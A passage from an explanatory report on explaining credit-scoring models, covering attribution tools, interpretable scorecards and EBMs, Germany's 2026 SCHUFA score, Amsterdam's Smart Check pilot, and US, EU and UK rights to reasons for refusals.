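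LIME's inventors ran these tests themselves, on problems where a wrong reason is easy to spot, such as classifying an animal as a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Lending data will sometimes contain an equally obvious mistake, such as a customer number that happens to predict default because the lender assigned numbers in batches. But reviewers are less likely to question a familiar feature such as months at the address.

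Applicants know the facts about themselves, so they can also catch errors that reviewers would miss. The applicant in the earlier example had lived at one address for five years, but a faulty database turned this into zero months, and he was refused the loan under the lender's stricter threshold. If the lender sent him several counterfactuals, one could be that he would have got the loan after 30 months at his address. He would see at once that something was wrong, although neither he nor the letter's author knew anything about the database. Wachter and colleagues give this kind of checking as one reason for using simple counterfactuals. Such checking works even if the explanation is a poor guide to the rest of the model.

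Tests on lending models also give qualified support to attribution methods. In 2022 FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess published an evaluation of explanation tools, some free and others from seven companies, on models for consumer credit. Some of the tools reliably identified features that mattered to a model's refusals, even when the model was complex, but the tools differed and none was best for every purpose. Lenders therefore have reason to test a tool on their own model before they rely on it. As with a language model's stated reasons, they can change the named features and rescore. This would show whether the tool names features the model barely uses, but it would not expose every fault. A model's owner can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

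## Models built to be read

A lender that distrusts its explanation tools can instead use an inherently interpretable model, one whose rule is simple enough for people to read directly. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones.

### Rudin's argument and the reply

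Her main objection is that a separate explanation can't be right about every case. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the same rule, and the lender could use it to score people instead. If it matches the model's answer for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody tells applicants which group they are in. Even when an explanation matches the model's answer, it may use different features to reach it.

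Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. The COMPAS risk score can use more than a hundred facts about a defendant, and Rudin worries that a typing error in one of them could affect how long someone stays in prison. She contrasts it with a three-line rule that a learning algorithm found in data from Florida. The rule predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check it in seconds. But it counts age and sex against some defendants, so many people may reject it even though it is easy to read.

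Rudin expects readable models to lose little accuracy when the data are tables with meaningful columns. If many models fit the records about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Analysts who can read a model may also notice faults in the data and fix them. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version of this proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

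The usual objection to simple models is that they can't represent complicated patterns and therefore predict less well. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as contentious, with one side holding that simple models seldom predict less well in practice. Rudin's argument makes a good simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one for a particular lender, so the lender has to build one and test how well it predicts.

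### How a points table is made

The oldest readable format in lending is the points table, or scorecard. The invented lender can turn its logistic regression into one by choosing a scale. Suppose 500 points mean even odds of repayment, and every 20 points double those odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the log-odds, so one unit of log-odds equals 20/0.693 = 28.9 points. A late payment adds 0.7 to the log-odds of default, so it lowers the log-odds of repayment by 0.7 and the score by about 20 points.

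| | Points | First applicant | Second applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 572 | 572 | 572 |
| Each 10% of the limit in use | −5.8 | −46 | −17 |
| Each late payment | −20 | −40 | 0 |
| Each year at the address | +3.5 | +3 | +17 |
| Total | | 489 | 572 |

The lender's 20% threshold corresponds to four repayments for every default, which is two doublings from even odds, so the pass mark is 540. The first applicant falls 51 points short. The decisions are the same as before, apart from rounding, but she can now check hers by adding whole numbers.

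Most real scorecards also divide each feature into bands, and the learning algorithm sets the points for each band separately. An applicant might get 40 points for no late payments, 15 for one, and 0 for two or more. The points don't have to change by the same amount from one band to the next, but two nearly identical applicants can get different points if they fall on either side of a boundary between bands.

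### One curve per feature

Additive models extend this idea by replacing each weight with a curve:

log-odds of default = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Suppose the curve for credit use is at 0.2 for people who use 60% of their limit and 1.1 for people who use 80%. An applicant who goes from 80% to 60% lowers her log-odds by 0.9, whatever her other features are. With boosted trees, the same change could affect each applicant differently.

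The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns such curves by gradient boosting. Schwartz and colleagues describe how it takes the features in turn, fits each small tree to a single feature, and adds each feature's trees together into one graph. Each tree changes the scores so little that the order of the features hardly matters, and training can take ten thousand rounds. Caruana and colleagues used a model of this family to find the asthma pattern among pneumonia patients.

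An EBM can also include some pairs of features, each drawn as a coloured map that is harder to read than a single feature's curve. The map shows a correction to the two features' separate curves, so a reader has to add all three together before deciding who is riskier. In Schwartz and colleagues' loan data, the map for income and loan amount seemed on its own to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default, although the two curves indicated the opposite. Including as many as nine pairs improved one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%, and Schwartz and colleagues conclude that lenders can sometimes leave pairs out.

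### Searching for small whole numbers

Some learning algorithms search directly for a table with a few small whole numbers that people can add in their heads. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) names SLIM, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk as examples. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is easier but can cause large errors. If four features have weights of 0.4 and a fifth has 2.1, rounding leaves 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. Someone with only the first four features gets log-odds that are 1.6 too low, which understates their odds of default by a factor of about five.

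RiskSLIM, which Rudin developed with Berk Ustun, allows only whole-number weights, for example from −5 to 5, and minimises

average log-loss + C × (number of features used)

With C at 0.01, the program includes a feature only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01. Ten candidate features allow 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, sets of weights, so the program can't try them all. Instead, it calculates the lowest loss that any table in a large group could have, and discards the group if it has already found a table with a lower loss. FasterRisk is faster but doesn't guarantee finding the best table, and it offers several good tables for people to choose from.

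### What readability costs on credit data

Schwartz and colleagues compared readable and complex models on Lending Club loans. They trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on later ones, up to December 2018, which is close to how a lender would use a model:

| Model | Features | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 87 | 0.665 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 87 | 0.669 |
| EBM | 87 | 0.674 |
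| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 20 | 0.664 |
| EBM | 20 | 0.672 |

The EBM did slightly better than the boosted trees, and adding features beyond the top ten did not substantially improve performance. Another readable design, which feeds yes-or-no answers from small trees into a regression, did worse than both. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2023 credit-scoring study by Dessain and others that also found EBMs comparable to boosted trees.

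This supports Rudin, but the team did not tune its models extensively, so a specialist might have got better results from the boosted trees. The short list of features is also less transparent than it looks. The applicant's FICO score ranks first or second in all three full models, but FICO keeps its formula secret, so anyone reading the curves can't see how the score was calculated. Living in New York and having no recorded length of employment are further down the list, and a borrower could understand both features without seeing why either should matter.

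Baesens and colleagues found larger gaps, with plain logistic regression scoring up to 0.054 lower in AUC than boosted trees in the results given earlier. A readable model that used curves instead of straight lines might close some of that gap, but a gap of that size could be worth a lot to a large bank. The loss from using a readable model seems to range from nothing to an amount that lenders would care about, which is a good argument for Rudin's milder proposal.

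Lumadjeng and colleagues ask how far an already readable model can be simplified. Their starting model multiplies features together, each raised to a power. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum, so every part of it is visible, but their formula for Lending Club loans has 42 features. They simplified it in stages, and did the same for a set of 30,000 credit-card customers:

| Version | Loans | Credit cards |
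| --- | --- | --- |
| All features, exact powers | 0.886 | 0.380 |
| Strongest features only | 0.885 | 0.377 |
| Strongest features, direction of effect only | 0.642 | 0.381 |
| Yes-or-no conditions worth 1 to 5 points | 0.329 | 0.303 |
| Yes-or-no conditions, simply counted | 0.300 | 0.334 |

Each figure is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of real defaulters among the people a model flags as it flags more people. Random guessing would score 0.10 for the loans and 0.22 for the cards.

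In one run, seven of the 42 loan features were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. They included the total paid so far, the last payment and the time since that payment. A lender knows these only once a loan is running, and borrowers who default have usually stopped paying. The result is relevant to monitoring existing loans, but it is little help in judging how many features a lender needs when someone applies.

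The poor results for points reflect a deliberately crude method. Lumadjeng and colleagues cut every continuous feature once, at its median, to isolate the effect of turning quantities into yes-or-no answers. A scorecard with several well-chosen bands would keep more of the information.

Simplifying a formula can also change who is affected. In a fraud dataset, the formula gave a customer's sex a power of 0.01, compared with 0.56 for the number of customers sharing an internet address, so sex had almost no influence. The simplest version flags a customer only if all four of its conditions hold. One of those conditions is sex, so the rule never flags customers of the other sex.

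The team also showed 36 people the loan and fraud rules without their accuracy figures. For every format, at least 92% of answers about how a given condition affected the prediction were correct. Respondents from finance and risk chose the direction-only rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose points or counts in 72%. These findings about preferences are tentative because the finance and risk group had only 14 people and the AI group had 20.

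### Germany's new SCHUFA score

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people. In March 2026 it introduced a score of 100 to 999 points based on twelve criteria, which it calls the world's first completely transparent score for checking creditworthiness. Consumers and companies see the same number, and anyone can add up the points. SCHUFA's pages give the points for nine criteria in the table below, and Expatica, a website for people living abroad, gives the maximum for the other three. The twelve maximums add up to 999.

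| Criterion | Points | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment defaults | 264 if none; 100 if just settled, 135 after one year, 152 after two | SCHUFA |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 if none, 82 for one, 44 for two, 0 for three or more | SCHUFA |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 for none or one, 71 for two, 40 for three, 0 for four or more | SCHUFA |
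| Age of current address | 0 below seven months, then 6, rising to 63 at ten years and 94 at twenty | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 below six months, rising to 81 at fifteen years; 24 without a card | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 below three months, rising to 69 at twenty years; 18 without a contract | SCHUFA |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | Up to 66 | Expatica |
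| Longest remaining term of instalment loans | Up to 61 | Expatica |
| Property loan or guarantee for one | 55 if yes, 0 if no | SCHUFA |
| Identity check | 38 if yes, 0 if no | SCHUFA |
| Age of newest credit line | Up to 36 | Expatica |
| Credit status | 19 for an instalment loan repaid properly, 0 for one that is open or ended badly | SCHUFA |

Someone with an unpaid default gets no score at all, and SCHUFA simply reports the default to the company that asks.

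Press reports, including IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, often say that the old score used 250 criteria. *The new SCHUFA score*, published by BBVA, a bank that uses the score, refers to about 250 individual data points. BIIA, a trade association, reports that SCHUFA chose the twelve criteria from 250 possible ones, which could mean that the old scores used only some of the 250. SCHUFA's own account of the change does not mention the figure, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed.

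There is also little evidence that the model SCHUFA replaced was too complex to read. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg describes the 2001 version as based on logistic regression. The scores that the new one replaces date from 2016, and SCHUFA attributes the change to new consumer habits and a demand for transparency. If the method stayed much the same after 2001, it was hard to inspect mostly because SCHUFA kept it secret, and publishing the points was the right remedy.

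SCHUFA also changed some weights. Enquiries used to account for 40% of its score for banks, and according to SCHUFA they now account for around 20%. This fits the published points, where the two kinds of enquiry are worth at most 216 of 999, or 22%. Several enquiries within 28 days count only once, so comparing credit cards over a fortnight no longer lowers the score with each enquiry.

Consumers still complained about the new SCHUFA score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (June 2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, analysed cases that advice centres had recorded from March to May. Consumers said their rating had dropped although nothing in their finances had changed. They objected to losing points for moving home, switching to a cheaper provider or never having needed a credit card. Some had written to SCHUFA and received only general information. The advice centres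 select striking cases to describe in detail, and vzbv says these cases can't show how common such problems are.

The points explain much of what puzzled these people. Someone who moves after ten years at one address loses 63 points. Suppose a customer's only bank contract is a ten-year-old current account with an overdraft, and she replaces it with a cheaper one. She loses 35 points for opening the new account and, once the old one stops counting, another 49 because her oldest contract is now new. Getting a first credit card also lowers the score, because having no card earns 24 points and a new card earns none. After a year, the card still earns only 23.

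One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts was dismayed to score 695. The table shows that none of the twelve criteria measures savings or income, so his money didn't help, but it doesn't show whether leaving them out is sensible. Another consumer asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA's only explanation for counting the age of an address is that statistics show a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who moved recently. This may well be true, but SCHUFA gives no default rates, and a person can follow such a rule without being able to make sense of it.

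Some people may also have read too much into the drop. The old and new scores use different scales and criteria, so switching models can lower a person's grade without any new information about them. One man reported that the old system had raised his grade the day before the new one lowered it sharply.

Younger people have a more specific complaint, which is that they lose points for having short credit histories. SCHUFA lists date of birth among the data behind its older scores for particular industries. According to Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that the new score does not use age, origin, sex or name as criteria. But a 22-year-old who took out a bank account with an overdraft and a credit card at 18 gets 23 points for the account and fewer than 59 for the card. That is at least 68 points below the maximum for those two criteria, however carefully he has managed his money. Length of credit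 history may also help predict repayment, as late payments did for the third invented lender. Measuring how much it helps would require the default rates by age.

### Choosing features people understand

If people have trouble understanding the features, a developer could take that into account when selecting them. Rossberg and colleagues developed a questionnaire in which people rate how well they understand each feature. Part of it covers what the feature means and how it is measured, and part covers how it relates to the outcome. The SCHUFA complaints concern the second part, since people know what an address is but don't see how it relates to the outcome.

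A pilot study started with the ten most informative features in each of two datasets and kept the five that its 54 respondents understood best. Accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points compared with using the five most informative features. Some ratings were unexpected. Respondents gave hearing in the left ear the worst rating in the medical data, probably because they didn't know the measurement scale.

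In the follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting explanations on people. They used two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about identifying smokers from medical measurements. In the smoking dataset, the method replaced an enzyme level and serum creatinine with age and weight. Accuracy, averaged over the two possible outcomes, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in both datasets.

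When 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the new ones scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data. Neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the two kinds side by side and said which they understood better. The estimated chance of choosing the new kind was 64.5% for the telephone data and 71.5% for the medical data. These results are compatible because direct comparison makes small differences easier to notice. However, both tests measured only how well people felt they understood the explanations.

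Neither study used credit data. The follow-up used familiar features but put them in a random forest, which is not a readable model, and explained its predictions with SHAP. A lender could use the same method to select features for a points table.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a readable model, Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025, using access the city gave them. Smart Check was an EBM with 15 features, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes.

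The city tested the model for bias before using it and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference on past cases. In a 2023 pilot on new applications, the bias was in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and women.

The city could not have found this by reading the curves. A curve might show that several recent addresses raise the score, but not how many people with several addresses are women, or how many of those women submitted correct applications. The city could learn that only by comparing the model's flags with the outcomes for each group. The applicants in the pilot were also not the people whose records the city had reweighted.

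Smart Check also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the project after the pilot.

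## What a person who is scored can find out

A refused loan applicant has only her own record and the lender's letter, so she can't compare outcomes for whole groups, as Amsterdam did. She depends mostly on what the law makes the lender tell her. American law entitles her to a short list of reasons, and EU law to an explanation of how her data led to the result.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

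American lenders must give reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The relevant section, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

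Under the CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of her car lowered her score, the lender must name it, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

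Lenders can derive these reasons from a points table by subtraction. Suppose a third applicant at the invented lender uses 80% of her credit limit, has paid late once and moved in four months ago. She scores 507 points, and the pass mark is 540. The commentary accepts two comparisons. The lender can compare her points for each feature with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants:

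| Feature | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit use | −46 | −24 | 22 | −26 | 20 |
| Late payments | −20 | −10 | 10 | −12 | 8 |
| Time at address | +1 | +4 | 3 | +12 | 11 |

The first comparison gives shortfalls of 22, 10 and 3 points, so the reasons in order are credit use, late payments and time at the address. In the second comparison, time at the address moves ahead of late payments. If the lender treated only the top two as principal reasons, it would tell her about either her late payment or her address, depending on which permitted method it had picked. (For a points table, the second method gives the same split as the most common version of SHAP.)

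The applicant receives the names of the features but not the numbers. She needs 33 more points, which she could get by cutting her credit use from 80% to 22%, but the lender doesn't have to tell her that. It also doesn't have to tell her that her late payment lowered her score by 20 points, or that she would have been refused even without the late payment.

A person who is refused a loan can also receive two sets of reasons, one for the refusal and one for their credit score. The Lending Club models that Schwartz and colleagues trained relied heavily on the applicant's FICO score, so a lender using such a model would probably have to name the score as a reason for refusal. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the score itself and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent enquiries is one of them. According to the CFPB's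 commentary, listing those factors doesn't replace the lender's own reasons for refusing the loan.

### Reasons when features interact

Both comparisons in the commentary work only if each feature has its own points. Features have no points of their own in the invented lender's small decision tree. The tree put the first applicant's default risk at 83%. With one fewer late payment, it would be 28%. For someone who uses 70% of the limit, the same late payment makes no difference, because the tree uses late payments only for people who use more of their limit. So there is no average number of points for late payments to subtract hers from.

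The lender could use an attribution method such as SHAP to divide her score among the features. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. But the rule was evidently written for scorecards. When a model has no separate points for each feature, nobody can calculate what those two methods would have given, so the lender has nothing to compare its results with.

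The tree didn't use her address when it scored her, so her address can't be one of the reasons she is given. Suppose the lender has adopted its stricter threshold of 10%. She reads that credit use counted against her, pays her card down to 70% of the limit and applies again a month later. Her risk is now 16%, and the lender refuses her again, this time because she moved in less than a year ago. Both letters would be accurate, but the first didn't tell her that her recent move could count against her.

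### What the CFPB withdrew

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender can't excuse itself from giving specific reasons because its algorithm is too complex or opaque for the lender to know them. The CFPB added in a footnote that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that these are accurate, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. A second circular, from September 2023, covered lenders that use data not normally found in a credit file or application. According to text reproduced by Compliance Alliance, a trade body, a lender does not comply with the law if its reasons are too broad or vague to tell the applicant specifically why it refused her.

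On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duty did not change, because it comes from Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The rule makes no exception for complex models, and the commentary still requires lenders to describe accurately the factors they scored. A lender that can't tell which features lowered an applicant's score is in much the same legal position as before. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's explicit warning about relying on untested explanation tools.

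### When a score is itself a decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions, with safeguards such as human review. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

These rights left a gap when one company calculated the score and another used it. Case C-634/21 began after a German applicant who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision, but the lender didn't know the formula. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that situation, the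 company that calculated the score must give the applicant an explanation.

The test is easy to apply to a lender that refuses everyone below a certain SCHUFA score. It is harder to apply if the score is one of 20 features in the lender's own model, or if an employee looks at the score alongside payslips. A credit bureau's own duties depend on how heavily each of its customers relies on the score, but the bureau may not know this.

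### What the explanation must contain

*Explaining Credit Scores*, by Langenbucher and Bauer, describes the leading case on what an explanation must contain. A phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too low. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the information the GDPR required, and a court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice exactly what it had to provide.

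The Court ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay that quotes the judgment at length, reports that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the applicant to see which information about her it used and how. The explanation must be concise and in plain language. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

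This goes further than some earlier rulings by national courts. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the general weight they give each factor across all cases. Such weights can mislead an individual. In his example, income may account for half of a model's decisions overall, while one person's refusal depended on her credit history. If the invented lender published its weight of 0.7 for each late payment, an applicant who has never paid late would still not know why it refused her.

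A company may object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the 2025 judgment, it must then give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she sees. National law cannot automatically deny access when a trade secret is involved.

The conflict is real, because even explanations without formulas can give a rule away. The invented lender could tell the first applicant that it would accept her in any of three cases, each just inside its threshold:

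- no late payments and 60% of her limit in use
- one late payment and 25% of her limit in use
- no late payments and 49 months at her address

The first two show that one late payment counts as much as 35 percentage points of credit use. The first and third show that 20 points of credit use count as much as 39 more months at the address. From these ratios and any one of the three cases, a competitor could work out whether the lender would accept almost any other applicant. Three sentences would reveal nearly the whole rule, though not the exact probabilities. Three such sentences about a boosted model with 20 features would reveal far less, so a lender has more reason to cite secrecy when its model is simple and easy to explain.

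According to Górski, courts and authorities have balanced these interests by letting companies withhold source code and exact parameters while disclosing the kinds of data they use and the main factors. An applicant therefore doesn't get enough information to recalculate her score. *Dun & Bradstreet*, an article on the judgment, calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest such decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and makes the balancing procedure burdensome. The criticism is fair for an expert working for an applicant, who might find an error in the formula that a plain-language summary wouldn't reveal. Most applicants would probably find such a summary more useful than the code.

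### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The GDPR's condition that a decision be solely automated excludes many loans. The banks in the ECB's workshops said that humans make most of their lending decisions, with support from a model. Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, the EU's new law on consumer credit, closes much of this gap because it applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision.

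Under this article, a consumer can ask for human intervention and for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its provisions apply from 20 November 2026.

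Article 18(3) of the directive also limits what lenders may consider. The assessment must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. A consumer who learned that her email provider had counted against her, as it could have at the German furniture retailer in Berg and colleagues' study, could argue that this is not the kind of information the article allows. The lender might reply that a customer's email provider predicts default. She could win the argument without knowing the model's weights, but she would have to find out that the lender had used her email provider.

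Górski notes that the meaning of "logic" remains vague. It could cover anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a set of formulas. Several companies may share responsibility for a system without knowing how each other's parts work. A lender that buys its scores may be able to explain how it used a score but not what produced it. The applicant may then have to send a separate GDPR request to the credit bureau.

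A human reviewer who sees only the score and the applicant's file can correct a wrong address or add an unrecorded payment, but has no better basis than the applicant for judging whether the model weighs her features sensibly.

A third right comes from Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which entitles people affected by certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, though in 2026 lawmakers postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 may not apply to borrowers at all, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that Article 18(8) therefore takes its place for credit.

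His reading follows the wording, but the two rights don't match exactly. Article 18(8) covers how the lender assessed the consumer, while Article 86 also covers the role the system played in the decision procedure. A court could find that Article 86 still applies to whatever the directive leaves out, or to loans outside the directive's scope. Article 86 matters more for other people who are scored, such as job applicants and buyers of life insurance, because they have no equivalent of the consumer credit directive.

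### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

British consumers have fewer rights to an explanation. They are generally not entitled to be told why a credit application was refused, according to Sargeant (2026), a legal researcher at Cambridge. Data protection law used to partly fill this gap for fully automated decisions, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed those safeguards just as the EU's court was strengthening them.

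The largest test of such explanations nevertheless comes from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that they were the applicant in five invented credit applications. For each application, participants saw the applicant's details, the algorithm's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for each correct answer.

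Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it based its decision only on debt collection accounts, so it refused someone who earned £180,000 and used 11% of his available credit. In the third, it left out several important facts, including an income of £280,000.

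The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where they came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm used, how important each was and in which direction it counted. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The first column below gives the share of people who answered correctly with the first explanation, and the other columns give the difference in percentage points:

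| | Data available | Features used | Combination | Combination and exact rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Important features ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Telling people how the algorithm worked made two of the three groups slightly better at spotting wrong data, but it made people considerably worse at spotting a bad rule. It also made them more confident. Of the people given the features-based explanation, 85% could name the most important feature, compared with 67% of those given the data-based explanation. But 41% of them could pick out the correct description of the algorithm's role in the decision, compared with 46% in the first group, and overall they challenged its mistakes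 less often.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. Consistent with this, adding the exact rule to the combination lowered correct answers by 12 points when the algorithm relied on one feature and by 5 when it ignored important ones. They add that the experiment was not designed to establish why this happened.

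Challenging every refusal would have got four of the five decisions right, or 80%. But 94% of the first group accepted the one correct refusal, so they were telling good decisions from bad. They may not have detected a fault in the algorithm, though. Their explanation didn't tell them which features the algorithm used, so they probably just thought that someone earning £280,000 should get credit. The researchers' own simplified model of who misses payments determined whether that judgement was right.

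The experiment has other limits. Real applicants, unlike the participants, know their own finances and care about the result. Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show whether the explanations were better than none. All three mistakes were refusals of people who looked like good borrowers. Someone whose refusal seems plausible, such as a heavy user of credit with two late payments, would have less reason to question a faulty rule. Still, this is the most direct evidence available on what the laws are meant to achieve, and the features-based explanation is close to the list of reasons that American lenders send.

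### A justification or a technical account

Górski goes further, arguing that technical explanations of a model suit its developers, and that giving them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" in which a company complies with the law and the consumer learns nothing useful. He wants lenders to give a justification, which would set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the reasoning that leads from them to the decision.

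Górski draws a comparison with a judge, whom people expect to give reasons that others can examine, not to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered before she reached a verdict. A court that relies on an expert also can't simply say that the expert has decided the matter. Górski argues that a bank that relies on a credit bureau's score should likewise have to do more than cite the score. He points to European data protection guidelines under which a company should explain why it considers the data relevant and how it built the profile, including any statistics it used.

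*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further, arguing that legal rights to an explanation are misleading because legal and machine reasoning don't match. This mismatch resembles Burrell's third kind of opacity. Górski thinks the existing rights can work if courts interpret them broadly enough.

He is right that a list of weights rarely helps a layperson. But his evidence comes from tests in which lawyers looked at texts with highlighted passages and from his own experience of building systems, and neither involved refused borrowers. The comparison with a judge is also less reassuring than it seems. A judge who can't write down good reasons for a verdict can change her mind. A lender that writes its justification after the model has scored an applicant can produce a persuasive text about the applicant's late payments when the score depended on her postcode.

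A separate justification for a decision can help keep the model secret. Górski mentions the American case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS risk score. The courts allowed the proprietary formula to stay secret because the judge had given other reasons for the sentence, so Loomis could not check whether his score was right.

The argument for technical explanations is that they allow this kind of checking. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a decision tree, trained on credit data, that refused an applicant but would have accepted him if he had asked to borrow 38 more. A counterfactual explanation exposed this, and LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. No sensible lender would defend such a rule, and a justification in ordinary language would probably have left it out. The researchers found this case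 by searching all the refused applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual, so it shows that an explanation can reveal such a rule but not how often this happens.

Even a correct counterfactual may not give an applicant grounds to have a decision overturned. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines the ways algorithmic decisions go wrong and suggests that counterfactuals, at least as lenders now use them, give people a sufficient basis to challenge few of these errors. The first applicant, for example, learns from her counterfactual that she needs to use less of her credit limit, but not whether the lender is justified in considering how much of it she uses.

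Others have tried to match technical methods to legal duties. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties fit the AI Act's duties, which a legal expert grouped into requirements. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues did something similar for data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors, and concluded that each field needs different properties. They found that current methods fall short of what the law requires, especially in correctness and in indicating how certain an explanation is. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so.

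American law lets a lender truthfully name "age of automobile" as a factor without giving any reason to accept the rule, while Górski's proposal could let a lender give a convincing argument without telling the truth about its model. The British experiment doesn't show which is worse, because none of its four groups received a justification. If people stop questioning a rule once they see it, a good argument for the rule might discourage them even more.

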